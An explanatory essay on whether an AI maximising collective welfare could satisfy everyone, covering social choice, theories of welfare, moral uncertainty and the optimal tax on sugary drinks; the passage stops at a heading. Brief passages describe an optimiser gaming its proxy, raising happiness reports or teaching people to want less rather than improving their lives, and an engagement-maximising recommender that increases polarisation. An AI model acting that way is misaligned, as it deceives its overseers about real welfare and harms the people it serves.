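# Disagreement about what is good for people, and whether a machine maximising collective welfare could satisfy everyone

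## What the machine would have to do, and what "satisfying everyone" could mean

Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence imagine a single system that works out what is best for everybody and then brings it about. An optimising machine of this kind would combine the welfare of everyone affected into one measure of collective welfare, score each possible course of action on that measure, and take the action with the highest score. Welfare means what is good for a person in itself, rather than what is useful only as a means, as money is for most people. Neither philosophers nor other people have ever agreed on what welfare consists of. People who do agree on that often weigh its parts differently, and people who agree on the weights may still deny that a machine, or its owner, has any right to act on them. Whether such a machine could satisfy everyone therefore depends on what exactly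 it would have to do and what would count as satisfying everyone.

### Where the idea comes from

In the late eighteenth century the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, proposed that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone's pleasure equally. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a small program, JEREMY, that does this calculation. The user lists the people an action affects and picks one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure and one of three likelihoods for each person. The program converts the levels into numbers from 2 to −2 and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds the results. An action that is very likely to please one person very much, and somewhat likely to displease two others somewhat, scores 1.6 − 0.5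 − 0.5 = 0.6.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow Bentham's theory at least as well as a person with the same data. They did not endorse the theory, because adding up pleasure can justify killing one person to save five, and they went on to build a system around several competing duties. JEREMY also leaves the harder part to its user, who decides which people to list and how pleased each of them will be. Gips's *Towards the Ethical Robot* likewise places the ethical part of such a robot in the function that rates situations, which generally means measuring each person's happiness and adding the amounts.

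The literature on superintelligence, meaning machines much smarter than any human, considers the same design without the limits on its power. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) prefers the term "machine superoptimizer", because "intelligence" suggests honesty and modesty, and a system can be extremely good at reaching its goals without having either. The paper compares such a machine to a genie that will enforce whatever moral principles people give it, literally and permanently, throughout the universe, so a mistake that JEREMY's user could disregard would become permanent.

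More recent versions rely on asking people. In a thought experiment described by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, an AI talks with every person for a couple of hours about their values, then concedes that it "can't make everybody happy all the time" (Confino, 2024, *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'*). A few months later, Altman was more hopeful and spoke of learning "the collective value preference" of everyone on earth (The Singju Post, 2025, *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI*), wording that assumes such a preference exists.

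Existing training methods already do a modest form of this adding-up. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a single scoring function to the comparisons, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the judges really disagree, the score is a collective choice, not an estimate of anything. In an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scoring function's shape, it ranks answers exactly as the Borda count, an old voting rule, would. Each answer is ranked by how often a randomly drawn judge prefers it to a randomly drawn rival, so answers that most people find tolerable beat answers that some love and others hate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals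 the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) explicitly treats designing an AI system as maximising utilitarian social welfare, and its test cases include human preferences about kidney allocation and food charity.

### The steps of the task

Turning "do what is best for everyone" into a decision takes at least five steps. Somebody has to settle whose welfare counts, define and measure that welfare, put different goods on one scale, add welfare across people, and decide how the machine chooses. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts much the same decisions under three headings: standing (who counts), measurement (how to find out what each of them values) and aggregation (how to combine the findings). Baum is writing about machines that follow society's ethical views rather than maximise its welfare, but adds that welfare-maximising designs run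 into similar questions.

The most basic question of standing is whether the machine serves the person who runs it or everyone it affects. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals and socially aligned when it pursues society's. The two differ because of externalities, the harms that a choice causes to people other than the chooser. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. The system is directly aligned because it achieves this goal, but socially misaligned because it sharply increases political polarisation, and the developer carries on regardless.

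To serve society, an optimising machine needs a rule for whose welfare counts. Baum notes that about a quarter of living people are under fifteen and cannot vote. Future generations could vastly outnumber the living. Many animals can also suffer. If AI systems ever counted, anyone could copy them until they outnumbered everyone else.

The choice of how to measure people's values isn't neutral either. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Her self-driving car would speed if it learned from her behaviour, but save fuel if it learned from her answers to a questionnaire, and either result could be said to reflect her values. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, in which the discount rates ran from −6 per cent (later gains count for more than present ones) to infinity (the future counts for nothing). Much of that spread appears to come from the method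 of measuring.

Even if the readings were perfect, the machine would still have to compare different kinds of goods within one life. JEREMY avoids this by counting only pleasure, but a machine that also counted health, friendship and liberty would need a rule for how much of one makes up for a loss of another. Some philosophers hold that certain goods are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all.

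The machine would then have to combine many people's welfare levels or rankings into one ranking for the group, a step called aggregation. Economists do this with a social welfare function, a formula that gives every option a single score. The versions Korinek and Balwit describe include Bentham's, which adds up everyone's welfare, and one named after the philosopher John Rawls, which counts only the welfare of the worst-off person. Neither can easily accommodate people who refuse any trade-off. In Baum's example, one person thinks heavy pollution is categorically wrong, and another thinks it is categorically wrong to tell people how to drive. A machine that measured the strength of these convictions could get an infinite value for both, and capping the values would misrepresent both people.

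A designer could try to avoid a common scale by keeping a separate score for each value and discarding any option that another option matches on every score and beats on at least one. Several options usually remain, forming what economists call the Pareto frontier, but the machine can carry out only one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) lists the ways to choose: an implicit weighting, which brings back the common scale; an arbitrary tie-break; or a human decision each time, which the paper rejects as unworkable for large numbers of decisions. Asking a human seems more workable for a handful of large public decisions, though the human would then be doing the optimising.

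Baum argues that the designers cannot leave all this to the machine and "let the AI figure it out", because the open questions concern how it would do the figuring. A democracy can vote on who may vote, but an existing electorate has to hold that vote. Women in the United States, for example, gained the franchise when men voted for it. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) makes a related point about theories that judge actions by their results. These theories have numerous "free variables", and people's intuitions conflict about the best values for them. "Maximise welfare" could therefore mean many different instructions, which would produce different worlds.

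### Four meanings of "satisfying everyone"

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe jointly own a vacant yard and can turn it into a garden, a playground or a workshop. Suppose also, generously, that the machine has measured their welfare correctly and that a point of welfare means the same for each of them.

| | Vacant yard | Garden | Playground | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
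| Ben | 5 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Chloe | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 15 | 20 | 22 | 20 |

A machine that adds up welfare builds the playground. A machine that follows the Rawlsian rule rejects the playground because it leaves Ana on 4. This second machine ranks the other two options equally.

Neither satisfies everyone if that means giving all three people their first choice, and no other option on the list could, since each of them wants something different. A clever machine might think of a fourth option that all three like better. That possibility is worth taking seriously, but the machine isn't guaranteed to find one.

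A weaker meaning is that nobody ends up worse off than before. A change that meets this condition and makes at least one person better off is called a Pareto improvement. The garden and the workshop both qualify. The playground has the highest total but does not qualify, because its noise leaves Ana a point worse off. It would qualify if Ben and Chloe paid Ana enough to make up for the noise, but a machine that only maximises the total has no reason to arrange the payment. The test also depends heavily on the starting point, because anyone who does well out of existing arrangements can in effect veto a change that would make them worse off. If the yard were already a playground, neither the garden nor the workshop would be a Pareto improvement, because Ben would lose by both.

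Satisfying everyone could also mean that everyone could accept the outcome for good reasons. Suppose Ben's small child has nowhere else safe to play, and Ana's loss is some noise in the afternoons. Ana may well have good reason to accept the playground, even if it leaves her worse off. Chloe could fairly object to the garden, because it takes up a yard that is one-third hers and does nothing for her. So an outcome can fail the Pareto test and pass this one, or the reverse. We can't tell from the table whether an outcome passes this test, because the table doesn't include people's reasons.

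Finally, everyone might accept the procedure, whatever the outcome. If the three agree to draw lots and the workshop is drawn, Ben gets the option he likes least but has no complaint about how it was chosen. By contrast, all three may be furious if a stranger plants the garden overnight without asking them, even though nobody is worse off.

Agreeing on "a fair vote" would not settle this case. Ben and Chloe prefer the playground to the garden, Ana and Ben prefer the garden to the workshop, and Ana and Chloe prefer the workshop to the playground. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, and the order of voting decides the winner. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785. The Borda count also fails to pick a winner, because it produces a three-way tie.

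Whether people accept the procedure also affects whether the outcome happens. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that an arrangement can coordinate people only as long as they keep accepting it, and that people who come to see it as illegitimate resist it, work around it or withdraw. If Ana padlocks the gate, the playground never produces its 22 points. Good intentions do not remove this difficulty. Korinek and Balwit observe that even a perfect altruist in charge of an AI system would become a dictator once the altruist's picture of society's preferences differed from the real ones.

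Their own standard is weaker than requiring any optimum. They call a system socially aligned if it respects the rankings on which people generally agree, and these rankings order the options only partially. In the yard example, nobody prefers the vacant yard to the garden, so the machine should not leave the yard vacant, but the three people agree on nothing else that would guide it.

### What people disagree about

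Such conflicts also arise over public policy. Taxes on sugary drinks raise prices so that people will consume less sugar. Some people see these taxes as a health measure, while others see them as government interference with private pleasures. Pandemic restrictions on movement, such as stay-at-home orders, slow the spread of infection but reduce people's liberty, income and contact with others, and they apply to people who weigh those things very differently.

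Opponents in such a dispute may disagree about any of four things. With the tax, they may disagree about the facts, such as whether it reduces disease. They may disagree about what is good, such as whether enjoying a cold cola is part of a person's welfare or a distraction from it. They may agree that health and enjoyment are both good but disagree about how much of one is worth how much of the other. Or they may agree on all of that and disagree about whether the drinker or the state has the right to decide.

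Vogt (2025), in *AI and Value Alignment*, distinguishes descriptive disagreements, which people typically know how to resolve (by counting, for example), from normative ones, which they typically do not. This distinction is useful but less clear than it looks. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that some conflicts are partly about which facts matter and how. For example, two people can accept the same figures on what a tax costs poor households but disagree about whether those figures count against it, and more data would not resolve their disagreement.

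The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes two meanings of "pluralism". Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none reducible to the others. A monist believes in one ultimate value, perhaps happiness, to which friendship and knowledge merely contribute. Political pluralism refers both to the fact that citizens hold different views of the good and to theories of how the state should respond. The entry notes that one can defend toleration without believing in value pluralism, and value pluralism does not imply that every system of values is equally true. People who are all monists can still quarrel over politics if their ultimate values differ. If they all accepted the same several values, with the same weights, they would have no such quarrel, though each might still face choices in which something of value is lost.

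If value pluralism is true, it may be impossible to find a common scale, even for a machine that serves a single person. Political pluralism doesn't affect that search, but it may stop people from accepting the result. Even if all values reduced to one and the machine identified it correctly, people who did not believe in that value would still have to pay the tax or stay indoors because of it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI should promote human flourishing, therefore calls for systems that can represent several conceptions of the good without converging on one ideal.

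## What is good for a person: three theories and what a machine would maximise under each

Even a machine that served only one person would need an account of what is good for that person. Suppose it serves Dora, who is twenty and has three futures open to her. She could run a café by the sea, where her days would be easy and cheerful. She could become a doctor in a mountain district, where she would learn a great deal, save lives and make close friends, but the work would exhaust her and she has never wanted to do it. Or she could paint. Dora wants this far more than anything else, though she knows it would leave her poor, lonely and often miserable.

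Most philosophers sort theories of welfare into three families, following Derek Parfit's 1984 classification. Hedonists identify welfare with pleasure, desire theorists with getting what one wants, and objective list theorists with several goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that benefit people whatever they feel or want. The machine would choose a different life for Dora under each theory.

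### Hedonism

Hedonists count every experience that feels good as pleasure, including the satisfaction of solving a problem or helping a friend. They define welfare as total pleasure minus total pain. They argue that it is hard to see how anything could be good for a person who never enjoys it. Agony also seems bad for anyone who feels it, and the reason is obvious without a theory.

In Bentham's version of hedonism, only the length and intensity of a pleasure count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a soul choosing between eighty years of rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. By Bentham's measure, the oyster's life is better if it lasts long enough. John Stuart Mill avoided this result by holding that some kinds of pleasure are worth more than any amount of others. But if reading Shakespeare counts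 for more because it is nobler, and not because it is more pleasant, then something besides pleasure is good for a person.

The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. It gives its users any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel, while they float in a tank with electrodes on their heads. They don't know they are inside it, and it never breaks down. If pleasure is all that matters, plugging in for life would be best for almost anyone, but few people want to. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of professional philosophers, 77 per cent of the 1,642 who answered this question would not enter and 13 per cent would. A refusal doesn't prove much by itself, because a person might stay out to look after her children. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) therefore changes the case so that the chooser is the last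 person alive and has no duties to anyone.

The best hedonist reply is to explain why people would be reluctant to enter the experience machine even if only pleasure were good for them. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people absorbed in games, work and friends. Those who believe that such things matter in themselves will therefore usually be happier, so a hedonist can welcome the belief while thinking it false. Some hedonists also suspect that the reluctance reflects attachment to the status quo, since people told that they are already in the machine are much more willing to stay than others are to enter.

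These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it, because a useful belief can also be true. In a variant based on a case by the philosopher Roger Crisp, one person lives a happy and accomplished life. Another is wired to a machine from birth and experiences a recording of that life, with an extra jolt of pleasure at the end. A hedonist must rank the second life higher. Neither duty nor the status quo explains why that ranking seems wrong.

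### Desire theories

The person in the tank wanted to write a novel and has not written one, so a desire theorist can easily explain what she lacks. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) sets out the standard form of the theory, on which a person benefits when what she wants actually happens, and benefits more the more strongly she wants it. She need not feel fulfilled, or even learn that it has happened. The main argument for the theory is that what is good for a person must have some connection with what she finds attractive. Desire theorists can also explain the appeal of the goods that rival theories propose, since nearly everybody wants pleasure, friends and knowledge.

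Economists had a more practical motive. Arthur Pigou, an early welfare economist, thought welfare consisted of states of mind, but he needed something he could measure, so he used money to gauge the strength of people's desires. Later economists dropped the states of mind and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself.

People's desires are often ill-informed. Heathwood's example is a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual remedy is to count informed desires, meaning what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. But a fully informed version of a person might love caviar, and serving caviar to the actual person, who hates it, doesn't benefit him. Some philosophers therefore ask what the informed self would want for the actual self. However, the informed self might despise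 the actual one, and if the theory requires the informed self to want what is good for the person, its definition of a person's good is circular.

Heathwood prefers to count people's actual desires and all the consequences of satisfying them. Eating the pie satisfies one desire but frustrates many others, such as the desire not to be ill. This is simpler for a machine, which would not have to simulate anyone's perfected self, but it faces an objection from a case of Parfit's. Someone offers to inject a person with a drug that gives no pleasure but creates an intense craving every morning, and promises a free lifetime supply. Adding up satisfied desires implies that the addict is better off. One response is to count only desires about one's life as a whole, though that seems to leave animals and very unreflective people with no welfare. A better one is to count only what a person finds truly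 appealing, not what she merely feels driven to get.

Desires also shrink to fit circumstances. A girl who grows up where no girls go to school may never want an education. Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences, and the political theorist Jon Elster compared them to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If welfare is getting what one wants, the girl loses nothing by staying at home. A machine could then raise her score by teaching her to want little, which may be much cheaper than building a school. The Happier Lives Institute describes the extreme case, in which people maximise their welfare by adopting only desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as the desire to have hair.

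Asking about informed desires helps when ignorance is the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. Asking about informed desires helps less when people know what they are missing and have given up hope of it. Not every adaptation is a loss, either. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to care about other things has not deceived herself. To distinguish her recovery from the girl's resignation, a machine would need some standard besides what each of them now wants.

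### Objective list theories

Objective list theorists have such a standard, since they count education as good for the girl whether or not she wants it. They also think that people want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing, and that desire theorists reverse this explanation. Their view fits what parents usually hope for their children, which is a list of things such as health, friends, knowledge and some success, rather than a single quantity.

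Critics ask why these items belong on the list and others do not. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, answers with a test of five conditions: most people want the good most of the time; most who get it welcome it, even if they had not wanted it before; the satisfaction lasts; people can come to appreciate a benefit they had not noticed; and they miss the good badly when they lose it. Reichlin finds that six goods pass: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. Revenge fails because the satisfaction soon fades. Health passes even though healthy people seldom think about it, because they feel its loss sharply.

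The more serious objection, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) raises, is that these list theories seem to allow something to add to a person's welfare even if it leaves that person "utterly cold". Reichlin replies that most reasonable people who try friendship or autonomy come to value it, so their attitudes tend to move into line with the list. This is a good answer for a shy teenager who has never had a close friend, but a poor one for a hermit who has had many and prefers solitude. Reichlin accepts that some people will never come to value these goods and holds that the goods are no less good for that, but what most people come to enjoy is weak evidence of what is good for this hermit.

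A hybrid theory handles the hermit better because it counts friendship as a benefit only to people who want or enjoy it. The list theory also has a political defence, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can believe that friendship would be good for the hermit and still oppose any interference with him. An optimising machine cannot separate what is good for the hermit from whether to interfere with him, because it does whatever scores highest. Its designer could add autonomy to the list, but a large enough gain in the other goods would still outweigh it.

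### Scoring Dora's three lives

| | Café | Doctor | Painter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism: average pleasure minus pain, from −10 to 10 | **6** | 3 | −1 |
| Desire theory: strength of satisfied minus frustrated desires | −3 | −11 | **3** |
| Objective list: six goods, each from 0 to 5 | 14 | **22** | 17 |

The second row assumes that Dora has three relevant desires: to paint (strength 10), to have easy days (4) and to have enough money (3). Painting satisfies the first and frustrates the others, which gives 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. The café does the reverse, and medicine satisfies only the desire for money. Because Dora already knows what each life would be like, her informed desires are the same as her actual ones.

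The third row uses Reichlin's six goods. As a doctor, Dora gets 5 each for knowledge and achievement, 4 for friendship, 3 each for health and autonomy, and 2 for aesthetic experience. As a painter, she gets 5 each for aesthetic experience and autonomy, 3 for achievement, 2 for knowledge, and 1 each for friendship and health. The café gives her 4 each for friendship and health, 3 for autonomy, and 1 each for the rest.

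Adding these scores gives every good the same weight. Reichlin does not do this, as he ranks none of the goods above the others and lets people set their own priorities. That is a sensible position for a philosopher, but it gives a machine no total to maximise. Different weights could change the result. For example, doubling the weights of aesthetic experience and autonomy would bring the painter level with the doctor, at 27 each.

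So a hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective list theorist could agree on every detail of the three futures and still give Dora different advice.

### What a machine could measure

The machine would need data to score each person's welfare. For hedonism, the closest existing measure is a detailed report of how people felt. In the Day Reconstruction Method, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt during each one. This takes about 40 minutes, according to a working paper on life satisfaction from the Happier Lives Institute. The ratings depend on memory, and two people who felt the same may give different numbers, such as 6 and 8.

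A machine that maximised such reports might also raise them without making anyone happier. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes a 2002 proposal to program a superintelligence to maximise human happiness, and the objection that the program would need some way to judge its own success. The paper argues that once a proxy becomes the goal, both people and AI systems tend to maximise the proxy instead of the value it stands for.

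Surveys more often ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, from 0 to 10, which takes half a minute or less. Life satisfaction differs from pleasure. Dora the painter might answer 8 after a wretched week, because she is living the life she chose. According to the institute's working paper, life satisfaction theories are a kind of desire theory that counts only desires about one's life as a whole, since people judge how life is going by comparing it with how they want it to go. The question therefore has the same faults as that theory: people who have resigned themselves to their circumstances count as doing well, and it cannot apply to a dog or a baby. The choice between measuring life satisfaction and measuring pleasure would affect policy, because a high income raises life satisfaction more than it raises day-to-day mood.

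Economists use choices as evidence of desire, and choices are plentiful and easy to record. They show what people picked, given what they knew and could afford. Judging by choices, the man who buys the cherry pie appears to gain from it, and Parfit's addict appears to gain from each injection. Choices also leave out internalities, the harms that people do to themselves and ignore when choosing. When a mother goes hungry so that her child can eat, her choice shows what she wants but perhaps not what is good for her.

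Health services often use quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Health economists give each state of health a weight, normally between 0 for being dead and 1 for full health, and multiply it by the time a person spends in that state. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs, the same as seven years in full health. The weights usually come from surveys in which members of the public say, for example, how many years of life they would give up to avoid a condition. QALYs therefore use people's preferences to measure health, which is one item on Reichlin's list. They omit friendship, knowledge and liberty except where these affect health. Patients often rate their own condition as less bad than outsiders imagine, and we can't tell from the number alone whether they know better or have lowered their hopes.

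The Happier Lives Institute proposes replacing QALYs, for many purposes, with a unit called the WELLBY, usually defined as one point of life satisfaction for one year. It reports that this change gives more weight to mental health. The WELLBY covers more of what people care about than the QALY does, but it also has the problems of the life satisfaction question.

### Spreading confidence over the theories

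Experts are divided over which theory is correct, which makes it hard for a machine to leave the choice to them. Heathwood and *AI Wellbeing* quote the same writers, who described desire theory as probably the dominant view among philosophers and economists. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, however, 53 per cent of the 967 philosophers who answered the question on welfare accepted or leaned towards an objective list, 19 per cent desire satisfaction and 13 per cent hedonism, while 25 per cent gave some other response. (The figures total more than 100 per cent because respondents could endorse more than one view.) The survey covered philosophers of every speciality but no economists, which may account for some of the difference. A bare majority is also a weak basis for deciding what is good for everyone, especially when objective-list theories differ on what belongs on the list.

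*Positive Alignment* would avoid choosing between the theories by treating them as parts of a virtuous circle, in which good character helps people reach worthwhile goals, and reaching them brings satisfaction and happiness. This often works, because someone who is healthy, loved, successful and cheerful is doing well on any of the theories. It doesn't help with Dora, because the ranking of her options depends on which theory is used.

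A more precise proposal is for the machine to treat the choice as a bet. It gives each theory a probability, multiplies each life's score under that theory by the probability, adds the results for each life and picks the life with the highest total. Suppose it gives the objective list a probability of 50 per cent, the desire theory 30 per cent and hedonism 20 per cent. The café then scores 0.5 × 14 + 0.3 × (−3) + 0.2 × 6 = 7.3. The first row below gives the totals for all three lives.

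| Units | Café | Doctor | Painter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as in the first table | 7.3 | 8.3 | **9.2** |
| Pleasure added up over 40 years instead of averaged | **54.1** | 31.7 | 1.4 |
| Each good on the list scored out of 50 instead of 5 | 70.3 | **107.3** | 85.7 |

The probabilities, each theory's ranking of the lives, and the relative sizes of the gaps between those lives are the same in every row. Only the units differ, yet each life scores highest in one row. In the second row, hedonism determines the outcome even though the machine considers it 80 per cent likely to be false.

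To maximise the expected result, a machine therefore needs an exchange rate between the value of satisfied desire if desire theory is true and the value of pleasure if hedonism is true. Neither theory supplies one, because they disagree about which of the two matters in itself. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, argues that the right method depends on what information the theories provide. Some moral theories only rank options, others also give the size of the differences in value between them, and only some give differences that can be compared across theories.

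If the machine had only each theory's ranking of Dora's lives, it could treat the rankings as ballots. But if it were equally confident in all three theories, the vote would go in a circle, as it did for the three owners of the yard, and no life would win. The café beats medicine, medicine beats painting and painting beats the café, each by two theories to one.

If the machine also knew the gaps between the scores, it could rescale each theory's scores to run from 0 for the worst available life to 1 for the best. With the same probabilities as before, the doctor comes first with 0.61, ahead of the painter with 0.49 and the café with 0.37. But these totals depend on which other lives are available. Suppose Dora is now offered a place in the experience machine, which scores 10 for pleasure, −9 for desire (she has her easy days, but no money, and only seems to paint) and 2 on the objective list,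 all for health. This option comes last, with 0.24, so she ought to refuse it. But it widens the range of the scores, which lifts the painter to 0.68 and drops the doctor to third place with 0.57, so the offer should apparently lead Dora to give up medicine.

A third approach is to find something that counts as good under every theory, most obviously pleasure, and use it as a common unit. Rethink Priorities' *theories of welfare and welfare range estimates*, which compares humans with other animals, argues that pleasure and pain make up a large part of welfare, even if they are not all of it. It concludes that the choice of theory would probably change its estimates of the differences between species by a factor of less than ten. That limit is useful when the alternatives differ by more than a factor of ten, but Dora's are closer, since making the units of the objective list ten times larger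 was enough to change the result for her from painter to doctor.

A designer who used pleasure as the common unit to connect the theories would also have to assume that it belongs on the list. Reichlin doubts that pleasure as such does, because it seldom gives lasting satisfaction.

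## Taxing sugary drinks: a dispute over people's own good

Economists have already tried, for one small policy, the sort of calculation that an optimising machine would have to make for every policy. In *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?*, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) estimate that the tax on sugary drinks that would maximise collective welfare in the United States is about 1.5 cents per ounce, or 18 cents on a 12-ounce can, but someone could accept every measurement behind that figure and still reject the tax.

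By the middle of 2019, seven American cities and 39 other countries had taxes on sugary drinks, most of them only a few years old. The average American adult gets about 7 per cent of all calories from these drinks. People in households with incomes below $25,000 get 200 calories a day from them, compared with 117 for people in households with incomes above $75,000.

### The welfare calculation

Allcott and colleagues aim to raise people's welfare, not to make them as healthy as possible. A government that aimed only for health would also ban steak and dessert, which people enjoy. If a woman knows the risks of cola and drinks it because the pleasure is worth more to her, her choice gives the state no reason to interfere. A tax can raise welfare only if drinkers fail to consider some harm when they choose.

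Part of that cost is an externality, mostly medical bills that other people pay. Two studies estimate that treating illness caused by sugary drinks costs about 1 cent per ounce of drink. Insurers and taxpayers pay 85 to 88 per cent of this, so the externality is 0.8 to 0.9 cents per ounce. The other part is an internality, the harm to themselves that drinkers ignore because they know little about nutrition or find it hard to resist a drink now for the sake of their health in twenty years.

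Suppose Emil drinks 100 ounces a week. The government introduces a tax of 1 cent per ounce, the shops add all of it to the price, and he cuts down to 80 ounces. The externality is 0.8 cents per ounce and the internality is 1 cent. The weekly effects, in cents, are as follows.

| | Emil | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the 80 ounces he still drinks | −80 | +80 |
| Enjoyment lost on the other 20 | −10 | 0 |
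| Medical bills avoided | 0 | +16 |
| Harm to himself that he had ignored | +20 | 0 |
| Total | −70 | +96 |

The lost enjoyment comes to only 10 cents because Emil gives up the ounces he valued least. He valued them at between hardly more than the old price and almost a cent more, so he loses about half a cent per ounce on average. Overall, the tax produces a gain of 26 cents a week. It is not a Pareto improvement, since Emil is worse off unless some of the revenue comes back to him. If the government spent his 80 cents on him, he would be 10 cents better off.

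So far, a cent has counted the same whoever has it. Most economists think an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so Allcott and colleagues give poorer households more weight. Poorer households pay more of the tax, which is a reason to lower it. But they also appear to have larger internalities, about a third larger in households with incomes below $10,000 than in those above $100,000, and they cut their consumption by more ounces when the price rises. The harm they avoid therefore counts for more, which is a reason to raise the tax.

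In simplified form, the formula is:

best tax ≈ externality + 1.2 × internality − allowance for the burden on poorer households

With Allcott and colleagues' central figures, in cents per ounce, this gives 0.8 + 1.2 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The factor of 1.2 gives extra weight to harm that poorer people avoid. The deduction of 0.5 for the tax's burden on poorer people depends on why they drink more. If they did so only because they had less money, the income tax would be a better way to help them, and the drinks tax would need no deduction. Allcott and colleagues find that tastes differ between income groups, so they make the deduction.

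*Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* (2019), the technical article behind the overview, puts the best national tax at 1 to 2.1 cents, depending on how the inputs are estimated. The best tax for a single city could be as much as 60 per cent lower, because people can shop elsewhere. The overview puts the net benefit of the best national tax at between $2.4 billion and $6.8 billion a year, or roughly $7 to $21 per American.

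### Measuring a mistake

The internality is the most important number in the formula and the hardest to measure. Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they buy, but here they have to show that some purchases are mistakes. To do that, they need to find people whose choices they trust and compare everyone else with them.

Earlier researchers used this method on medicines. Doctors and pharmacists are more likely than other people to buy cheap generic headache pills instead of branded ones, which suggests that many other shoppers waste their money. Allcott and colleagues applied the same idea to drinks. They surveyed households that already scanned their grocery barcodes for the market research company Nielsen. The researchers tested people's knowledge of nutrition and asked them whether they drank more sugary drinks than they should. People who knew less and people who reported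 less self-control bought more of these drinks, even after adjustment for demographics, concern for health and liking for various drinks. Extending this pattern, the researchers predicted that the average household would buy 31 to 37 per cent less if it had perfect self-control and knew as much about nutrition as a dietitian.

They then convert this difference into money. They estimate that a 1 per cent rise in price reduces purchases by about 1.4 per cent. If drinks cost 4 cents an ounce, a rise of about 1 cent, or 25 per cent, would reduce purchases by roughly a third. Ignorance and weak self-control raise consumption by about as much as a price cut of that size would, so the internality is about 1 cent per ounce. Their actual estimates range from 0.91 to 2.14 cents.

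This method assumes that ignorance and weak self-control cause the extra drinking, as Allcott and colleagues acknowledge. The causation could partly run the other way. A man may say that he drinks too much because he drinks four cans a day. He may also be repeating what his doctor tells him, without any wish to change. Pharmacists are a better guide to painkillers, since nearly everyone who buys one wants the same thing from it, whereas people want different things from a cola.

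A field experiment with grocery deliveries provides more direct evidence about self-control. Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger took orders in advance and let customers change them when the food arrived. The changes tended to make the orders less healthy, and a third of the customers wanted to restrict their own ability to make them. For that third, it seems reasonable to treat the earlier choice as reflecting their interests, but the other two-thirds did not ask for this restriction. Economists disagree about whether policy should follow people's long-run or short-run preferences, and purchase data alone can't determine which is right. Following long-run preferences amounts to adopting something like the informed-desire theory of welfare.

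### The tax that remains if drinkers know best

Suppose a critic trusts drinkers' choices and sets the internality to zero. Allcott and colleagues report that the best tax would then be around 0.4 cents per ounce, or 5 cents on a can instead of 18. (Simply dropping the internality from the formula leaves 0.3. The fuller calculation gives slightly more because a lower tax also puts a smaller burden on the poor.)

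The critic could also object to weighting people by income. If a dollar counts equally for everyone, both the factor of 1.2 and the deduction for the burden disappear. The table shows the results of applying these two choices to the same rough figures.

| Best tax, in cents per ounce | Extra weight for the poor | Equal weight for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Internality counts | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Internality is zero | 0.4 | 0.8 |

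The highest figure is more than four times the lowest, although the externality, the purchases and the response to prices are the same throughout. A machine with perfect data on all three would still have to choose a cell. Better data could help it choose a row, since whether people would drink less if they knew more is partly a factual question, but data cannot determine how much a poor person's dollar should count.

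The externality is also open to dispute. Some evidence suggests that obese workers with employer insurance bear the extra medical costs themselves, through lower wages. Obesity also appears to shorten lives, which saves the government money on pensions, an example Allcott and colleagues call "tragic". If such effects halved the externality, a critic who had set the internality to zero and kept the extra weight for the poor would be left with almost no tax.

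### What real taxes have done

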